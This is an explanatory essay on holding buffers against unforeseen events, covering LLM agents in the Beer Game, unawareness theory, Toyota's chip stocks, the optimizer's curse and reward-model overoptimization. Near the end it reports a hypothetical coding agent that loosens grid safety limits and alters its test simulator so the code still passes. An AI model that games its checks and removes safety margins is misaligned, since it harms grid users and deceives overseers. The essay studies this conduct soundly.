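The Beer Game is a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next firm up the chain. Deliveries take about two weeks, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Players who run short often order far too much, because they forget the stock already on its way.

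Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had language models play all four roles for 25 weeks, and repeated the game 30 times with each model:

| Model | Average total cost | Highest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |

Qwen-3 and GPT-5 mini had lower average costs than teams of students. But students are a weaker standard than the best possible policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents held the right amount of stock.

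The most expensive errors came from ordering too much once a shortage had begun, because the extra stock arrived after a delay, when the agents might no longer need it. When the researchers limited each agent's budget, costs fell by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

Experience within a game did not fix this. Orders varied more between repeated games as the weeks passed, even though every game had the same customer demand and the agents got feedback on costs. Having the model answer 100 times and taking the most common order didn't help either, which suggests that the problem was a poor ordering policy rather than random noise. Long and colleagues report much better results from further training on simulated supply chains, with the cost to the whole chain as feedback. So learning from experience can improve how an agent handles the ordinary swings in its training.

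*Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) describes a 20-round version in which customer demand doubles in round 4. Agents that shared their orders and reasoning kept over- and underreacting for more than ten rounds, at a cost of $7,300. With the paper's coordination method, they settled within three or four rounds, and the cost fell to $4,251.

### Preparing for a disruption and reacting to one

The lost orders and the doubled demand come closest to a surprise in these experiments. Neither cleanly tests how agents handle a disruption absent from both the training and the prompt, and both results mainly concern how well agents recover. An agent could recover quickly after a canal was blocked even if it had kept no stock to cover the week of the blockage.

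The games are also too short to reward preparation for rare events. A disruption with a 1-in-1,000 chance each week would occur in only about 2.5 percent of 25-week games. In the rest, an agent that held extra stock for it would score worse than one that held none, even if the stock was well worth its cost over the long run.

Most of the models are also older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which may make fewer ordering mistakes. And the experiments provide little evidence about a reinforcement-learning system that has trained for years on one company's records that contain few disruptions, where the danger of dropping a valuable buffer should be greatest.

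In a more direct test, researchers would specify a high penalty for shortages, let the agent run through a long quiet period, and then cut off supplies without warning. They would compare the stock the agent held the day before the cutoff with the best amount given the true odds of a disruption. They could include the disruption in many of the runs and then reduce its weight to match its real probability, as Frank and colleagues do in training.

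## Can an optimizer prepare for contingencies missing from its model?

Researchers can test an AI agent only against disruptions they have thought of, such as a sudden loss of supplies. Similarly, a planner can add only foreseen disasters to a model. An *unforeseen contingency* is an event missing from the world model. It differs from both a rare event that the model includes and an event that the planner has considered and ruled out.

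### Rain, an umbrella and a revolution

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, give the example of a person who can spend her money on an umbrella, save it, or invest it in Haiti. The value of each choice depends on the weather and on whether Haiti has a revolution:

| Choice | Rain, Haiti calm | Rain, revolution | Dry, Haiti calm | Dry, revolution |
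|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Save | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Invest | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 |

Someone who has never thought about a revolution considers only whether it will rain. If she takes it for granted that Haiti will stay calm, investing is worth 10 in any weather, so she invests. Someone who has thought about a revolution and given it zero probability also invests.

The two people may respond differently when a friend remarks that there might or might not be a revolution. The remark contains no information, so the person who had already ruled out a revolution still invests. But the person who had never thought of one may change her mind. If rain is as likely as not, the umbrella is worth 5.5 on average. Investing is worth 10 − 110q, where q is the probability she assigns to a revolution, so she should buy the umbrella if q is above about 4 percent.

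Dekel and colleagues use "unforeseen" for events that a person could usually have listed with enough time. More thought would therefore fix some omissions, which is the remedy proposed in the better-model reply. Deciding what to do about the omissions that remain is harder.

### Why standard models cannot represent unawareness

Economists usually describe uncertainty with a list of *states*, each a complete description of how things might be. A person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. In the standard version, she also knows what she doesn't know, because she can check the whole list. A basketball fan may not know how Vancouver did against Sacramento, but he knows that he doesn't know. But if it has never occurred to him that the league might put a team in Toulouse, he doesn't know whether it will, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.

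It isn't enough to drop the requirement that people know their own gaps. Dekel and colleagues show why, using assumptions that seem mild:

- If a person is unaware of a revolution, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of a revolution in particular, since knowing this would mean thinking of one.
- If she is unaware of something, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.

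Suppose she also knows everything that is true in every state, as people do in the standard model. In every state, she doesn't know that she is unaware of a revolution, so she must know that she doesn't know this. But she is unaware of her own unawareness, so she can't know that she doesn't know about it. The contradiction means that a person in this kind of model can't be unaware of anything.

The problem is roughly that one list of states has to describe both the world and the person's view of it. A model of unawareness needs two lists, such as the four states in the table and the two the investor considers.

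A person can add contingencies to her list without learning whether it is complete. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, drops the assumption that a person knows whatever is true in every state, and argues that she still can't know whether anything is missing. When a power company discovers that gas wells can freeze, it learns that its old model had a gap, but not whether its new model has another.

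### A rule that never looks better from inside

Even if a planner suspects that her model may be missing something, she will find it hard to act on that suspicion, as Grant and Quiggin (2012) explain in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*. Their planner has to approve or reject a project. Suppose, for illustration, that the project brings benefits of 10 and that she knows of a small hazard with a 10 percent chance of doing damage of 20. She therefore values the project at 8.

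She hasn't thought of a larger hazard, which has a 10 percent chance of causing 500 in damage. The project has a 30 percent chance of carrying this hazard instead of the small one. A study that costs 1 would reveal which hazard the project carries.

| Plan | Value in the planner's own model | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 8 | −6.4 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Do the study, and reject if it finds the large hazard | 7 | 4.6 |

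The study wastes 1 in her own model, because she can think of nothing for it to find. Any rule that restricts her choice, such as a rule to do a study or keep a reserve, has the same problem. She already picks the plan that scores best, and a rule can only remove plans from her list, so it can't raise the best score. An optimizer that judges a buffer only by its own model will therefore never find it worth holding against an event the model omits.

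In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2012), Grant and Quiggin prove that a planner who reasons only from the possibilities she has considered will always believe she has considered everything. She therefore can't express, within her model, a suspicion that it leaves something out.

Their solution is to let her reason from experience as well. She has often discovered possibilities she had missed, and she has never been able to establish that she had missed nothing. Induction, the reasoning that leads people to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, then supports the belief that she is missing something now. She can also notice that other people overlook things and infer that she probably does too. This evidence is about how her models have performed, so she can use it without naming what is missing.

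### Two precautionary rules

Grant and Quiggin propose a strict rule and a milder one. Under the strict rule, a planner who has a secure plan available rejects every plan open to unpleasant surprises. In the example, she rejects the project without doing the study, because the study might cost her 1 and gain her nothing.

The milder rule lets her choose an exposed plan if she can add a fallback that limits the damage. She does the study and can still reject the project afterwards. She gains 7 if there is no surprise and loses 1 if there is, so this is better than rejecting the project at once if the chance of a surprise is below 7 in 8. Grant and Quiggin show that, in general, the milder rule does better than the strict one if a surprise is less likely than not.

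Only someone who knows about the large hazard can calculate the true averages in the table. The planner can't do this in advance, but she can look at how well the rule has worked in similar decisions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because every course of action carries some risk. Grant and Quiggin avoid this by requiring a secure plan, usually the status quo. But the status quo isn't always secure, since an old standby unit that seems safe might catch fire. Grant and Quiggin also recognize that expecting surprises everywhere could be paralysing, so they let a planner treat familiar decisions as "small worlds" in which she optimizes as usual. Booking reserves for an ordinary day might qualify, but redesigning a grid probably wouldn't. Their case for caution also assumes that most surprises are unpleasant, and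 a planner who avoids everything poorly understood will miss some good opportunities.

The rule can also give someone else a reason to look for gaps. If a developer receives the benefits of a project and the public suffers the damage, the developer won't pay for a study that could only get the project refused. But if a regulator rejects every project that comes without a study, the developer has a reason to pay for one.

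A planner's suspicion that her model is missing something matters only if she can act on it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models a principal, such as a regulator, who may realize that she has overlooked some kinds of cost. She can't ask experts or investigate, so the realization doesn't change what she does.

### How large a buffer, and of what kind?

Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that induction from past surprises doesn't supply well-defined probabilities. Suppose that a power company has had three serious events in ten years that its models left out. It has good reason to expect a fourth, but it can't infer from this whether to hold 5 more units of capacity or 50, or whether to spend the money on turbines, stored fuel, cash or repair crews. The kind of buffer can matter more than the amount, as in the Texas storm, where extra gas turbines would have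 helped little.

A fallback is also easier to find for a new project than for a system that people already depend on. A planner can cancel a new project, but a power company's customers will still need heat in January. The company can, however, add protection that responds to an effect, whatever the cause. For example, a fuse cuts off the current when it gets too high, whether the cause is a faulty toaster or a cable chewed by a mouse.

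Sharma and Pursiainen recommend something similar for AI in infrastructure. They warn that in a truly new situation an AI system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. If it has to act without human approval, they want it to operate within fixed safety limits and have a fallback. They also cite international guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI.

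### A preference for longer menus

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) shows how someone can value flexibility without listing what might happen. The person chooses a menu of options now and picks one option from it later. Suppose a company can build a gas plant, an oil plant, or a plant that burns either fuel. If it knew which fuel it would want, the flexible plant would be worth no more than the better of the other two. If it would pay extra for the flexible plant, it acts as if it were uncertain which fuel it will want.

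Kreps proves that, under certain conditions, a list of *subjective states* can represent such preferences. The value of a menu is

V(menu) = Σ max U(b, θ)

Here U(b, θ) is the value of option b in subjective state θ. For each state, the formula takes the best option on the menu, and it then adds up the results:

| Plant | State 1 | State 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Oil only | 4 | 6 | 10 |
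| Either fuel | 10 | 6 | 16 |

State 2 can stand for anything that would make oil the better fuel, including events the company can't name. The owner of the old generating unit in an earlier example also paid to keep its options open, but it knew what news it was waiting for. In a 1992 passage that Dekel and colleagues quote, Kreps argues that a person who expects unforeseen events will want to keep "some ability to adapt". Many contracts provide this by giving someone the right to decide later instead of specifying what to do in every case.

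The theorem describes someone who already wants flexibility, but gives no reason to want more or less of it. To make an optimizer behave this way, a programmer would have to specify the states and values, which nobody knows.

People's choices don't fully reveal these numbers either. Dekel and colleagues describe a person who prefers longer menus and doesn't care what is on them. Suppose there are three options and three subjective states. If a different option is worth 1 in each state and the others are worth nothing, menus of one, two and three options score 1, 2 and 3. If the options are instead worth 2, 1 and 0 in rotating order, the same menus score 3, 5 and 6. The ranking is the same, so her choices between menus don't show which set of states she has in mind. Later versions of the theory add lotteries, which make it possible to identify the states but not their probabilities.

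The company can also choose only from options it has thought of. It might pay for a plant that can burn either fuel, and then a fault could stop the plant from burning anything.

### Stretching the modelled uncertainty

Shachter and Mandelbaum (1996), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, suggest guessing how much uncertainty a model has missed and adding it to the model's results. They multiply all the possible outcomes by a factor k, which spreads them out, and look at which plan is then better. For a person with constant risk aversion r, this changes the ranking of plans in the same way as multiplying r by k. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, she can rank plans by

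mean − k × r × variance / 2

Suppose a lean plan has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a buffered plan has a mean of 97 and a standard deviation of 10, and r is 0.01. The lean plan scores 100 − 2k and the buffered plan scores 97 − 0.5k. When k is 1, which means taking the model at face value, the lean plan scores higher, 98 to 96.5. Shachter and Mandelbaum would call the buffered plan more flexible because it scores higher at every k above 2.

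This has no effect on a risk-neutral optimizer. If r is zero, the scores stay at 100 and 97 however large k becomes. Shachter and Mandelbaum add that someone building a model for a risk-neutral user has little reason to include much of the uncertainty, so there may be little to stretch.

The method also adds uncertainty only where the model already has some. In the Texas reserve study's model, cold weather didn't make breakdowns more likely, so stretching the results would probably have exaggerated the summer risks and still missed the freeze. Shachter and Mandelbaum call their assumptions "hard to justify" and think the measure may be most useful for prompting people to come up with better plans.

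### Adding "something else happens"

A planner could also add a catch-all state, "something else happens", to the model. An ordinary optimizer could include this state in its averages if someone supplied a probability and a payoff for it.

The probability might come from counting past surprises. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules for predicting whether the next observation will be of a new kind. In one family of rules, a person who has made T observations of n different kinds puts the probability that the next one is new at

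(αn + θ) / (T + θ)

A higher θ means she expected more novelty from the start, and a higher α means past novelty makes her expect more of it. Suppose a grid operator has recorded 40 serious outages with 8 different causes. If θ is 1 and α is 0, as in the rule the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, the chance that the next outage has a new cause is 1/41, or about 2 percent. Raising α to 0.5 increases that chance to 5/41, or about 12 percent.

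The fivefold difference comes entirely from α, which is part of the person's beliefs and isn't derived from the record. The rules also assume that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which is doubtful for a grid whose equipment keeps changing.

The payoff is harder to estimate, because a count of new causes doesn't show how much damage the next one will do. Dekel and colleagues describe a method from the economist Paolo Ghirardato that uses a range of possible results and a degree of pessimism. If the investor knows only that Haiti could return −100 or 10, and gives the worse result a weight of w, investing is worth 10 − 110w. This is the earlier formula with pessimism in place of probability, so she again switches to the umbrella when w reaches about 4 percent. But she still has to know that −100 is possible.

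Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study agents with mistaken beliefs about cause and effect. One is a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, after which people began to breed them. In the basic model, an agent never suspects that its current beliefs are incomplete, no matter how often it has had to abandon earlier ones. In an extended version, the agent knows that it may be missing something, and values an action a at

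ξ(a) v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × the value in its own model

Here ξ(a) is the agent's estimate of the chance that action a leads to a surprise, and v* is its best guess at the value of a surprise. Both numbers come from outside its model. Because v* is the same for every action, the agent can favor actions that are less likely to bring a bad surprise, but it can't account for a buffer making a surprise less harmful.

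A buffer gets that credit only if the payoff depends on whether the company holds one. When the chance of a cold-week shortage is 0.5 percent, the standby unit costs $150,000 a year more than it saves, so a risk-neutral company sells it. If the company adds a 5 percent annual chance of "something else" to its model, it should keep the unit if it expects the unit to save more than $3 million in an average surprise, because 5 percent of $3 million is $150,000. It would therefore keep the unit if it guessed $10 million but sell if it guessed $1 million. A catch-all like this can make an optimizer hold a buffer, but a manager who wants to keep the unit can always pick a guess that justifies it.

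Two careful planners could go through the same unexpected disaster and reasonably disagree about how large a buffer to keep afterwards. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) asks how a person should revise her odds when she learns something she had never considered. Suppose a patient might have disease A, B or C, and his doctor tells him that C has two variants and that she has ruled one out. C becomes less likely, but the odds of A relative to B should stay the same. If the news is unrelated to anything the person had considered, however, the rules of probability allow almost any revision.

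### Toyota's chip stocks

Toyota had to decide what to keep in stock after the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan on 11 March 2011. The company had pioneered *just-in-time* manufacturing, in which parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them. Shirouzu reports in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* (Reuters, March 2021) that Toyota's production took four months to return to normal in Japan and six months elsewhere. The company estimated that the disaster might affect more than 1,200 parts and materials, and listed 500, including computer chips, that needed a more secure supply.

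Toyota then required suppliers to hold enough chips for two to six months, depending on how long a new order took to arrive. Supply Chain Dive also reports a Toyota executive's lower figure of one to four months. Parts suppliers, chip makers and traders hold the stock. Toyota pays for it by returning some of the price cuts it demands from suppliers each year.

The plan was a response to a natural disaster, but the 2021 chip shortage began when people bought more electronics during the pandemic lockdowns. Harman, which makes audio and display systems for cars, was running short of some chips by November 2020. Its agreement with Toyota required it to keep enough chips for at least four months of deliveries. In February 2021 Toyota said it expected no significant disruption, while Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and others had to slow or stop some production.

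Toyota's protection weakened in late summer. In August, Taipei Times (2021) reported that Toyota would cut its planned global production for September by 40 percent, from about 900,000 vehicles, and that it was the last major carmaker to make cuts. Toyota's *Adjustments to Domestic Production in October (as of September 17)* (2021) then announced stoppages on 27 of its 28 production lines in Japan.

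The stocks therefore helped prevent large cuts for about ten months after Harman first ran short, and for about seven months after rivals were in trouble. A few months' stock can last that long if deliveries shrink but don't stop. If suppliers still deliver 60 percent of what the factories use, the stock has to cover only the other 40 percent, so four months' worth lasts ten months.

It is harder to say when the stocks ran out, or whether all of them did. Companies held different chips, so some stocks probably ran out before others. Toyota attributed the October stoppages to a shortage of parts caused by the spread of COVID-19 in Southeast Asia "and other factors". Some of those parts may have been chips, but a stock of chips doesn't help when other parts are missing.

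Toyota had other advantages besides its stockpiles. An analyst quoted by Supply Chain Dive points to its financial stakes in some suppliers, which give it a closer relationship with them than most carmakers have. Experience of the 2011 disaster can't fully explain Toyota's resilience, since Honda is also Japanese and still had to cut production in early 2021.

### Preparing for effects instead of causes

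Toyota based the size of its chip stock on how long a replacement order would take. This practical rule let it prepare for chips arriving months late without having to foresee the cause, such as a rush to buy electronics during a pandemic.

Dekel and colleagues argue that a commuter choosing a route to work doesn't have to think of all the roadworks or ambulances that could delay her, as long as she has a good estimate of how long each route takes. Her past journey times already include delays whose causes she never considered. Similarly, a company's records of demand or late deliveries can include the effects of unknown causes, so a buffer it keeps for known causes may also protect it against unknown ones. This works if the new cause has a familiar effect of about the usual size, but fails if the effect is much larger than before or the cause also damages the buffer.

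A more general buffer protects against more kinds of effect but usually reduces each one less. Suppose a shortage of any part costs a carmaker 100. For the same money, it can hold a stock of chips, which prevents the whole loss if chips are the missing part, or keep a database of suppliers, which saves 20 whichever part is missing. The stock of chips is the better choice if chips will account for more than a fifth of shortages.

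Toyota's plan combines a database of its supply chain with the use of several suppliers in parallel. According to Fortune (2021), the database maps Toyota's suppliers and their own suppliers. Toyota's head of procurement at the time said it cut the time needed to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours.

This doesn't show that such buffers pay for themselves on average. The chip stocks became famous because chips ran short, and a fair calculation would also include what Toyota and its suppliers spent on securing parts that never ran short. Once a company has put "chips arrive months late" into its model, the event is no longer unforeseen, and a risk-neutral company will apply the same break-even rule to it as to any other rare disaster.

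Some of Toyota's protection came from knowledge that it hadn't acquired as a buffer. It opened its own chip plant in 1989 and later used it to make chips for its Prius hybrid. Shirouzu's sources, who include two Toyota engineers, say that what the company learned from designing and making chips was a major reason it avoided the early shortages. In 2019 Toyota transferred the plant to Denso, a supplier that it partly owns, to bring Denso's chip operations together. Two of the sources worried that Toyota might lose some of its knowledge as a result.

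## Does stronger optimization make an imperfect model more dangerous?

Learning how chips are made gave Toyota a better model of its supply chain. A company can also keep the same model and use more computing power to compare more plans. According to the better-model reply, fragility comes from flaws in the model, which suggests that searching harder should do no harm by itself. Here, *optimization power* means how many plans an optimizer can compare and how far those plans can depart from familiar ones.

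### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner at the power company estimates the value of several plans for next year, all of them equally good. Each estimate contains a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million, so she is as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it. But she picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is usually one she has overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. With three plans, the highest estimate is too high by $0.85 million on average.

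The gap grows as she compares more plans. In the last two columns of the table, the plans' true values also vary, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1:

| Plans compared | Excess in the winning score, equally good plans | Winning score, varied plans | True value of the winner, varied plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

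With n equally good plans, the excess grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so it keeps rising, but more and more slowly. For a million plans, it is about 4.9.

The last column shows why the curse alone is not a reason to avoid searching. If the planner scores every plan equally accurately, a longer search finds a better plan, though not one as good as its score. She should still pick the plan with the highest score. She goes wrong only if she takes that score at face value, for example by keeping a cash reserve that would be large enough only if the plan earned 4.6.

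The curse is weaker when one plan is clearly better than the rest. If three plans have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the planner picks the best one 73 percent of the time and the winning score is too high by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler originally reported that last figure as 0.22, but corrected it after fixing an error in their simulation (2007).

### When more search picks a worse plan

The choice itself can go wrong when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the company has run one plan with a large buffer for decades and knows that it is worth 10. It also considers lean plans, each really worth 8. Nobody knows much about what their failures would cost, so each score has an error with a standard deviation of 1. A lean plan can win only if its score is too high by more than 2, which happens to any given lean plan 2.3 percent of the time.

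| Lean plans considered | Chance that the company picks one | Average true value of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9.95 |
| 10 | 21% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 90% | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 8.0 |

The scores are equally accurate in every row, and the company does worse only because it considers more plans.

The search favors whichever plans the company knows least about, which need not be the lean ones. A company with long experience of running lean could compare a thousand untried kinds of storage and choose a useless buffer. But lean plans with short records are especially likely to look too good, because their failures are rare and a short record usually misses them.

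### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior about what such plans are usually worth. If the errors and the true values both follow normal distributions, the adjusted score is

m + (score − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average value the planner expects before scoring the plan, τ is the standard deviation of true values around m, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage* because it pulls scores towards m, the noisiest ones furthest.

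Suppose the planner believes that lean plans are worth 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have the same standard deviation, so she halves each score's distance from 8. The best of 1,000 lean plans typically scores about 11.2, which shrinks to 9.6. That is less than 10, so she keeps the buffer. (If every plan had the same prior and equally noisy scores, shrinkage would lower the winning score without changing the winner.)

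She can often estimate the prior from the plans' scores. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis does this, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper from 2007, notes that both papers use it. Suppose the scores of 1,000 lean plans have a variance of about 1, and the errors alone would produce a variance of 1. Then the plans' true values must be nearly equal, and she should value every lean plan at about 8, however high its score.

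With a correct prior, a plan's adjusted score equals its true value on average, even for the plan that scores highest. This supports the better-model reply, because an optimizer that knows how unreliable its scores are can then only improve its average result by considering more plans, apart from the time and computation the search takes.

But shrinkage corrects only the errors that the planner can describe. Suppose her model leaves out the possibility that gas wells freeze, and so overrates every lean plan by 3. The scores now cluster around 11 instead of 8, but their spread is the same as before, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. If she estimates her prior from these scores, she will value the lean plans at about 11 and give up a buffer plan worth 10. As with any unforeseen contingency, the correction has to come from outside the model.

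### Optimized portfolios

Investors have decades of data on what happens when an optimizer uses noisy estimates. The standard method, *mean-variance optimization*, picks the mix of assets with the best trade-off between average return and variance, both estimated from past returns. Richard Michaud argued in 1989 that such optimizers maximize errors, because they put the most money into assets whose estimates are too favorable.

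Suppose two shares are equally good. Each earns an average of 5 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. An investor with a risk aversion of 3 should put about 22 percent of her wealth in each. After ten years, chance will typically make one share's average return look about 2.8 points higher than the other's. If she optimizes with estimates of 6.4 and 3.6 points, she puts 140 percent of her wealth in the first share and takes a short position in the second worth 96 percent of her wealth. She takes such large positions on a small estimation error because the shares move so closely together that the trade looks almost safe.

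DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 investment models with a rule that needs no estimates: put the same amount in every asset. Several of the models were designed to reduce estimation error. Across seven datasets, none consistently beat equal weights. In simulations based on the American stock market, the optimizers needed about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Popular accounts have turned the second figure into advice to wait 500 years before optimizing, though *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* calls the academic story "messier".

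Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of these datasets with returns up to 2023. They measured performance with the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation, after trading costs. They also tested a version of the optimizer that could not sell short, meaning that it could not bet on an asset to fall. The table gives monthly ratios:

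| Assets | Equal weights | Optimized, latest 10 years of data | Same, no short selling | Optimized, all past data | Same, no short selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| US industries | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Countries | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Three US market factors | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 21 US portfolios | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
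| 24 US portfolios | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

The optimizer did very well on data it had already used. On US industries, its ratio would have been 0.55 with hindsight, compared with 0.06 when it had to invest using only the previous ten years of data. Shrinking the estimated returns raised the ratio slightly on all six datasets, but equal weights still did better on four of them.

The ban on short selling weakens the optimizer by removing many of the portfolios it could choose. The ban improved results on four of the six datasets when the optimizer used ten years of data, but worsened them on four of the six when it used all past data. So limiting optimization tended to help when the estimates were poor and to hurt when they were better. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and five of the six datasets cover the same American market. The longest records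 were only about 41 years, so the optimizer sometimes beat equal weights with far less than 250 years of data.

Optimization can produce concentrated plans outside finance too. *De-risking solutions to optimization problems* (Bienstock and Sisson, 2026) describes a shipping model with more than 10,000 possible activities, where an activity is the shipments on one link at one time. The best plan used only about 150 of them, and the top ten carried about 40 percent of the total weight, so a problem on one of those links would do a lot of damage. Bienstock and Sisson add a penalty for concentration and report that there is often a much less concentrated plan that costs only a little more. In those cases, the exact optimum saves very little money in return for a large risk.

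### Optimizing against a learned reward

Developers train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, which learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing too strongly for this score. Because human judgments are expensive, a large reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized answers to score well on the small models, and used the large one to check the results.

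Their simplest method was *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favorite. As n grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell. The researchers fitted the gain with

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure, and for best-of-n it rises from about 2.4 at 1,000 answers to 3.2 at 60,000. α reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors offset that usefulness as d grows. The researchers chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

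They then varied the parts of the system separately:

- Larger reward models led to better answers, and their scores held up better as the search went further.
- More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.
- A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, started with better answers and gained less. Its results peaked at almost the same d, and its reward model overrated its answers by almost the same amount.

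So the damage came from how far the search moved from ordinary answers rather than from the size of the model that generated them, although the researchers tested only two sizes.

The optimizer's curse alone cannot explain the fall in real quality. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the shrinkage formula would apply, and real quality would keep rising with the predicted score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the search reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the reward model also gives high scores to answers that are far too long.

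This is still a live problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a high score from a reward model is not enough, and recommends checking the final system against fresh human judgments. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a search should go for a given amount of data. In their theory, the average gain cannot exceed

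σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the search budget, which equals d², and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. σ is the spread in answer quality, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The limit depends on whichever is scarcer, search or data. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by data by only about 37 percent.

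They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge and searches of up to 8,192 answers. The best gain they could achieve rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, as predicted, though the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Each doubling of the data therefore lets developers search only a little further. In the theory's ideal case, the reward model's scores already allow for its own errors, so searching past the limit neither helps nor hurts. Real reward models usually lack this property, so more search can make the answers worse.

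### When the agent knows its world and the objective is wrong

Better knowledge of the world can make an optimizer more dangerous if its objective is slightly wrong. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A very capable agent loosens the limits, which removes a safety margin, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent would do little harm because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

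Marklund and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, a safe objective for such an agent must contain a lot of information about what people want. Suppose 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, each outcome has a 1-in-a-million chance of being achievable, and the designers want a safe result at least half the time. The formula then requires at least 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. They argue that the real requirement is astronomically larger, because each outcome is a long history of events and very few histories are achievable. But nobody has measured these quantities, and the main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones.

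They also show that an agent with an imperfect objective can do better than leaving things alone, as long as something limits its optimization. Two common limits are keeping its behavior close to that of an earlier system and stopping its training early. Both also limit how much the agent learns about its environment.

### Planning inside a learned simulator

Many AI systems plan by testing actions in a simulator learned from records. The planner feeds each prediction back in to get the next one, so small errors can accumulate until the simulated system is in a state that no record covers. A planner that compares thousands of schedules will tend to pick one that these errors make look better than it is.

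Buffers are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose a company has always kept its gas store at least 20 percent full, so its records don't show what happens below that level. The pressure drops and the gas comes out too slowly, but a simulator that extends the pattern from fuller stores may predict normal deliveries. The planner would then conclude that selling the last of the gas does no harm and that the buffer is useless.

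A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. The designers train several simulators on different samples of the records and rank plans by

average predicted profit − λ × standard deviation of the predictions

Where the records are plentiful, the simulators agree. Elsewhere they often don't:

| Plan | Profit predicted by five simulators | Average | Standard deviation | Score if λ is 0.5 |
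|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the store 20% full | 100, 101, 99, 100, 100 | 100 | 0.6 | 99.7 |
| Drain it to 5% | 130, 90, 125, 60, 115 | 104 | 26 | 91 |

Without the penalty, the planner drains the store, but it keeps the buffer at any λ above about 0.16, even though its objective is otherwise risk-neutral.

Research on reward models supports this kind of pessimism. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and others showing that optimizing against an ordinary reward model can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, as long as the data cover the good options well enough. They also cite work on combining several reward models, including a paper by Eisenstein and others. According to its title, this approach reduces the exploitation of errors but doesn't eliminate it. Models trained on the same data can share a mistake. If all five simulators extrapolate from fuller stores in the same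 way, their predictions will match, so the penalty for draining the store will be close to zero.

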